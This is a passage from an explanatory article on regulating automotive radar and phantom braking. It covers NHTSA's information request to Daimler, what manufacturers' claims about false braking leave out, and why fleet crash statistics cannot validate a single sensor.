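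Regulating systems after release lets them reach the road sooner and be judged in real traffic, but it is slow. NHTSA took more than four years to close the Tesla case, and in April 2026 it was still gathering basic technical data for the investigation of Daimler's trucks that began in May 2023. This approach also depends on complaints, and nobody complains when a driverless car fails to detect an object but doesn't hit it.

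China, like the EU, requires government approval of a vehicle model before sale. Its mandatory ADS standard builds on the draft UN technical regulation. China's representative told the January meeting that the national rules contain additional and more detailed provisions, in line with the country's regulatory system. Detailed tests would make manufacturers easier to compare than an open safety case does, but developers could tune a network to pass the listed scenes, and it can still fail in others.

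A manufacturer that sells in all three markets could use one set of radar evidence for most of this work. In the EU and China, an authority can demand more evidence before the first sale, while in the United States a regulator may not ask for the radar's false-positive rate until drivers have complained.

### What companies publish about their radars

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent to Daimler, shows how much a regulator would need to know to judge a claim about false braking. The agency asks for the required false-positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real obstacles detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes. The agency also asks how the system recognises and handles false tracks, how much misalignment it tolerates, and how interference from other radars affects it. It requests Daimler's SOTIF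 analyses, any comparison with competitors, and the location, speed and braking force of each reported event. Failing to answer can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

None of the requests includes training data or whether the test recordings came from roads and weather absent from training. This matters for learned models because, without that information, a low false-positive rate could have the same weakness as the scores on K-Radar's official split.

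WardsAuto's *Countering the Phantom Braking Phenomenon*, an article that promotes 4D imaging radar, asserts that high resolution and advanced processing let this kind of sensor detect "nearly no phantom objects" and so eliminate phantom braking. Measuring height should help with bridges, but a higher-resolution radar still detects mirror images and only locates them more precisely.

"Nearly no" could also describe very different products. A radar that reported a lasting false obstacle in one frame out of a million would do so about once in 28 hours at ten frames per second. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this makes about 3,600 a day. Another radar might achieve a tenth of that rate by raising its threshold and missing more pedestrians. To compare the two, a buyer would need at least the following:

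| Missing from the claim | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| False obstacles per hour, and how long they last | A one-frame error rarely makes the car brake |
| Missed pedestrians and vehicles at the same setting | A higher threshold improves one figure and worsens the other |
| Hours driven, by weather and type of road | An average can hide a high rate in tunnels or wet snow |
| Origin of the test data | Scores fall on roads absent from the training data |
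| Versions of the radar, firmware and network | The result applies only to that combination |

The most specific public statements about false braking are in recall filings, which the law requires. Toyota identified the sensor, the object and the effect of the car's orientation. Hyundai described the software fault and gave the dates on which engineers reproduced it. These filings cover failures that have already happened, so they are of little use for estimating how a new radar will perform. Daimler can also ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, which would prevent other carmakers and researchers from learning its false-positive rate.

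### Why a safe fleet does not validate its radar

Some companies publish crash statistics instead. Waymo, for example, compares the crash rate of its robotaxis with that of human drivers. These figures are the best evidence of whether the whole service is safe where it operates, but they cannot confirm a claim about its radar. The cars also use lidar and cameras, so the crash rate may be low because those sensors corrected the radar's mistakes. The crash rate also depends on the planning software, the choice of streets and the decision to pause in bad weather.

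A fleet's crash rate may barely change even when one sensor becomes much less reliable. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 100 crashes per million hours, 0.4 of which follow false braking caused by radar. If a firmware update made this kind of braking ten times as common, the rate would rise to 103.6 crashes per million hours, an increase of less than 4 per cent. The operator would need roughly 60 million hours of driving before the update and another 60 million after it to distinguish this rise from chance. Counting how often the camera or lidar overruled the radar could reveal the change within days.

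A supplier that sells the same radar to another carmaker cannot rely on the first car's safety record. If the new car has no lidar, radar errors that lidar caught in the first car may go uncorrected. A poor crash record is not proof that the radar failed, because the radar may have detected the obstacle correctly and the planning software may have ignored it. To measure the radar's own performance, the operator has to store each sensor's output before the system combines them and compare it with what was on the road.
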